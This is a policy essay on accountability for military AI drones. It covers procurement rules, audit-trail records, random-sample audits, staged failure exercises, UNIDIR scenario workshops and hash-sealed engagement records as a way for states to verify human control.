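A reviewer who needs the supplier's data depends on what the buyer wrote into the contract months or years earlier. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) uses public documents, interviews and a closed workshop to examine how states are speeding up their purchases of military AI. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how governments are carrying out their promises of responsible use while buying faster.

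Ukraine has gone furthest in letting front-line units choose their own equipment. They can buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details of that review are public. The American Replicator initiative, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and public documents do not show how thorough reviews fit into that schedule. Britain now aims to deliver equipment within five years and digital projects within three. In November 2025 it began piloting the AI Model Arena, which scores competing models against the defence ministry's benchmarks.

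Goussac and Boulanin want buyers to ask whether they need AI for the task, keep an independent ability to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who makes each decision. They also want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test methods. For the drone, the contract could give the army the right to see the training data and every known fault, and forbid the supplier from installing updates without permission.

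Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the American rules for buying software by applying them to a hypothetical program. The program combines images, radar and intercepted signals into target recommendations, and a person makes the decision. For comparison, they also applied the rules to a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance on five problems (data, testing, security and traceability, maintenance, and human oversight) as explicit, partial or absent. "Partial" meant that relevant guidance existed but was not specific enough for an office to apply consistently.

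For the targeting program, only the guidance on testing was explicit, and only when the office also used supplementary documents. The other four ratings were partial. On human oversight, the department has principles about accountability and switching systems off, but its core instruction on software does not require an oversight plan, or a check before the main development phase that operators will be able to oversee the system. Lugo and Davis thought the ordinary rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner, whose users can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather.

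One person assigned all the ratings, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have agreed. Both programs are fictional, and the study covers only the planning stage. Real offices might fill the gaps without being required to, or ignore even an explicit rule. The study's list of principal documents also omits Directive 3000.09, whose requirements for interfaces would apply if the targeting software were part of a weapon. The ratings are reasonable evidence that the software rules would let an office buy such a program without an oversight plan, but not that any office has done so.

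Government auditors can go further because they have access to an agency's internal records and staff. In 2023 the GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on how to acquire AI, and Courtney thinks the resulting gaps remain. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite a 2025 GAO report on the project to connect sensors and commanders across the American services and their allies. The auditors recommended a framework to guide investment and measure progress, and a way to share lessons. Like the GAO's warning about the shrunken test office, these findings concern management. Congress can learn from them that the department is poorly placed to buy and check AI, but not whether anyone could explain a particular strike.

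### What the drone would have to record

Lugo and Davis also found that the software rules do not clearly require a record linking each release to its data, training settings, model and configuration. They warn that without this record, a team may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a flaw in the code, poisoned data or a compromised component.

An audit trail for the hypothetical drone would also need to link the software to the people involved. In the ambulance example, nobody could tell whether the software, the operator or a superior was at fault. The records below would let investigators find out.

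| Record | Contents | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Versions of the software, model and training data; settings; known faults | Which system flew, and whether someone already knew of the fault |
| Approval | Legal conditions, tested operating limits, waivers, names of those who accepted the risk | Whether the flight was within what officials had approved |
| Launch order | Rectangle, duration, type of target, maximum number of attacks, weather, expected civilians, names of the drafter and the authorising officer | Who set the limits, and with what information |
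| Flight | Images, position, time, every object examined with its label and confidence score, actions by the safety monitor | What the software did, including what it passed over |
| Operator | The picture on the screen, delays in the link, commands sent and received, name, hours on duty | Whether the operator could see the problem and stop the attack |
| Command | Messages and calls, including refusals and orders to continue | Whether a superior overrode the operator |
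| Aftermath | Later images, reports of casualties, aborted attacks, a list of everyone who opened or copied the files | What the drone hit, and who had the opportunity to alter the evidence |

The operator's screen needs to be recorded separately from the drone's camera footage because a weak link can blur a sharp image. The clocks on the drone and the ground station also need to match. If the station's clock is three seconds fast, an abort command sent two seconds before an attack will appear to have been sent one second after it.

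Forty minutes of video at eight megabits per second takes up 2.4 gigabytes, far less than an ordinary phone can hold, so storage is not a serious obstacle. Keeping the record is harder if the enemy shoots the drone down, so the drone should transmit short summaries whenever it has a link. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy before anyone clears the memory for the next flight.

Engineers cannot tell from the log why a neural network mistook an ambulance for an army vehicle. But if the army has kept the exact version of the network, they can run it again on the same images, edit out the mud on the red cross and see whether the label changes. If an update has overwritten that version, they cannot run this test and can only guess at the cause.

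### Tracing a sample of decisions

An auditor can check whether such records exist in practice by choosing attacks at random and trying to trace each one to the officer who authorised it, the order or legal condition that allowed it, and the stored evidence of what happened. Suppose a force has carried out 400 attacks and cannot trace 20 of them. A random sample of 59 attacks would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20.

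The auditor should draw the sample from independent sources as well as the unit's own log, because the log will omit any attack that nobody recorded in it. These sources include ammunition returns, maintenance records and hospital reports. The sample should also include attacks that operators aborted and, for a decision-support program, targets that reviewers rejected.

Auditors also need to check whether the officers who signed the forms had read them. An auditor can ask an officer, who answers without looking at the file, what limits applied to an attack and what danger it posed to civilians. An officer who remembers nothing about an attack last week may have signed the form without reading it.

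An attack can pass this audit and still be unlawful, because the auditor has shown only that someone can be held accountable for it. An internal inspector's report may be enough for a minister who trusts the inspector, but a parliament has better reason to believe a national audit office that chose the sample itself.

### Staging a failure

Auditors usually have weeks to find a document, but after a real mistake, drones with the same fault may take off again within the hour. An army therefore also needs to know how quickly it can find the cause.

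Three weeks before an exercise, the organisers could slip a warning into the supplier's fault reports that the unit's version of the drone software mistakes lorries under tarpaulins for army vehicles when the sun is low. On the morning of the exercise, they tell the unit, using made-up images, that a drone has hit a dairy lorry. Observers time how long the staff takes to identify the software version, find out who received the warning, work out who has the power to ground the drones, and get that person to do it. Because the organisers planted the warning, they can score the answers for accuracy as well as speed.

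An army that flies twelve drone missions a day and takes nine days to ground the drones after someone reports a fault will fly 108 missions with that fault in the meantime. The organisers can make the test more realistic by sending the responsible officer on leave, or by classifying the warning so highly that the unit isn't allowed to read it. Such an exercise might have shown where the early warnings about Patriot were held up.

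The unit should not know the date of the exercise, or it will prepare the files in advance. Even a surprise exercise makes the organisation look better than it would in a real investigation, because when the incident is invented, nobody has a reason to lose documents to protect their career.

### Scenario workshops

Officials can rehearse the legal decisions without any drones or records, using realistic scenarios written by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in wars with armed groups. UNIDIR (2026) had announced a field manual, which appears to have come out in June as this compendium. States can use the scenarios to test their rules of engagement, train legal advisers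 or support a weapon review. According to UNODA, UNIDIR planned four ninety-minute workshops with them during the last week of the Geneva expert talks.

The compendium deliberately offers no legal conclusions. UNIDIR had found in earlier consultations that many disagreements about autonomous weapons come from older disagreements about humanitarian law, which the new technology makes worse. For example, two delegates may both accept the rule of precautions but differ over whether it requires an attacker to keep watching a road after launch. Having them both decide the same case reveals that difference.

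Such a workshop can show the other participants how an official reasons when not under pressure. It does not commit the official's government, and that country's armed forces may reason differently. A ministry would learn more by running the scenarios itself, with the measured error rates of its own drone, and seeing whether its lawyers, engineers and commanders reach the same answer.

### What one state can check about another

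Arms inspectors prefer things they can count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked alike from outside but carried different warheads. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable instrument exists for AI.

Two physically identical drones may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval. Satellite images cannot show this difference, and a radio link proves little because the operator may use it only to watch. An inspector who examined the code would not know whether the army changed it afterwards. Combat provides some clues. If drones without a fibre-optic cable keep hitting moving vehicles while jamming blocks every radio link, their software is probably guiding at least the last part of the attack. But that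 would not reveal whether a person had picked the vehicle beforehand, or what limits a commander had set.

For now, governments mostly have confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion through openness but do not limit weapons. REAIM's A Coruña text invites states to voluntarily share their legal review methods, hold joint table-top exercises, visit one another's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Sealed records of attacks would be a more ambitious measure.

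| Method | What it can prove | To whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing review practice | The state has a procedure and people who can explain it | Governments at the meeting, or everyone if published | Whether the state reviewed a given weapon, and with what result |
| Voluntary report | The state has made a claim that others can hold it to | Anyone who reads the report | What the state left out |
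| Demonstration | One weapon obeyed its operator and its limits on one day | The visitors, especially if they chose the test | What software the weapon runs in war |
| Sealed record of an attack | Nobody has changed the record since the sealing | Investigators whom the state lets open it | Whether the record was honest and complete to begin with |

States already share some review practice. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a forum held for this purpose in 2015. Australia has convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the national presentations at the third, in Geneva. The ICRC and Goussac and Liivoja accept that a state may describe its process and keep the outcomes secret. A state could also safely publish how many weapons it reviewed, restricted and refused in a year. These totals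 would show whether the procedure ever changes a decision, without revealing anything about any one weapon.

A voluntary report is most useful when it contains something that others could prove false. If a government declares that its drones never search for more than forty minutes, a video of one still searching after three hours would embarrass the government by disproving the claim. Such evidence could not disprove a statement that the government is committed to human judgement.

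Demonstrations are more convincing if the visitors place the decoys, jam the link and choose when to order an abort. Even then, the host could load more cautious software for the visit. A demonstration can therefore show that the weapon can be controlled, which is useful if a drone's maker says it cannot be recalled, but not how the host's army uses it.

### Sealed records

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check, after an attack, whether a human had been in control, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. The state would record each engagement, including what the operator saw and did, but give an international body only a digital seal of the recording. If an incident later led to an inquiry, investigators could check the recording against the seal.

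The seal depends on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single pixel produces a different string. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a video from its string or make a second video with the same string. If the state later gives investigators the recording, they repeat the calculation, and a matching string shows that nobody has altered the file since the state deposited the seal.

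A seal does not show that the file was true when the state sealed it. A dishonest army could program the drone to log an approval that no operator gave. A short deadline for sealing the file, such as an hour after landing, would leave little time to invent a convincing video, but it would not stop a forgery prepared in advance. An army could also leave an attack out altogether. If investigators found the wreckage of its drone and the army could not produce a sealed record, that would count against the army. An accurate recording would at least let investigators see how long the operator had looked at the target.

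The main objection is secrecy. A recording would show an enemy how sharp the drone's camera is, which camouflage fools it and how crews react to jamming. Even the number of seals would reveal how many attacks an army was making. Few governments would give such information to an international body during a war.

The body would hold only the seals. The army could also hide the number of attacks by combining each day's seals into a single seal and depositing one every day, even when there were no attacks. If a day's seal covered a thousand attacks, the army could later prove that a particular recording was among them by disclosing about ten further strings, without revealing any other recording. It could seal the operator's screen, the commands and the raw sensor data separately, and open only the parts that an inquiry needed. Investigators from neutral countries could view those parts on the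 army's premises.

This largely answers the worry about routine disclosure, but a government could still refuse to open a recording after a disaster. Refusing would reflect badly on the government but wouldn't prove what happened. An enemy might also invent incidents to see recordings, so a treaty would have to require some evidence first, such as a confirmed site and named victims.

An army could start without a treaty by depositing its seals with a national court or audit office. The unit in the ambulance example could still wipe its drone's memory, but the court would hold a seal with no matching recording and could ask who had destroyed the file. If a headquarters edited the recording to blame the operator, the operator's lawyer could show that it no longer matched the seal.
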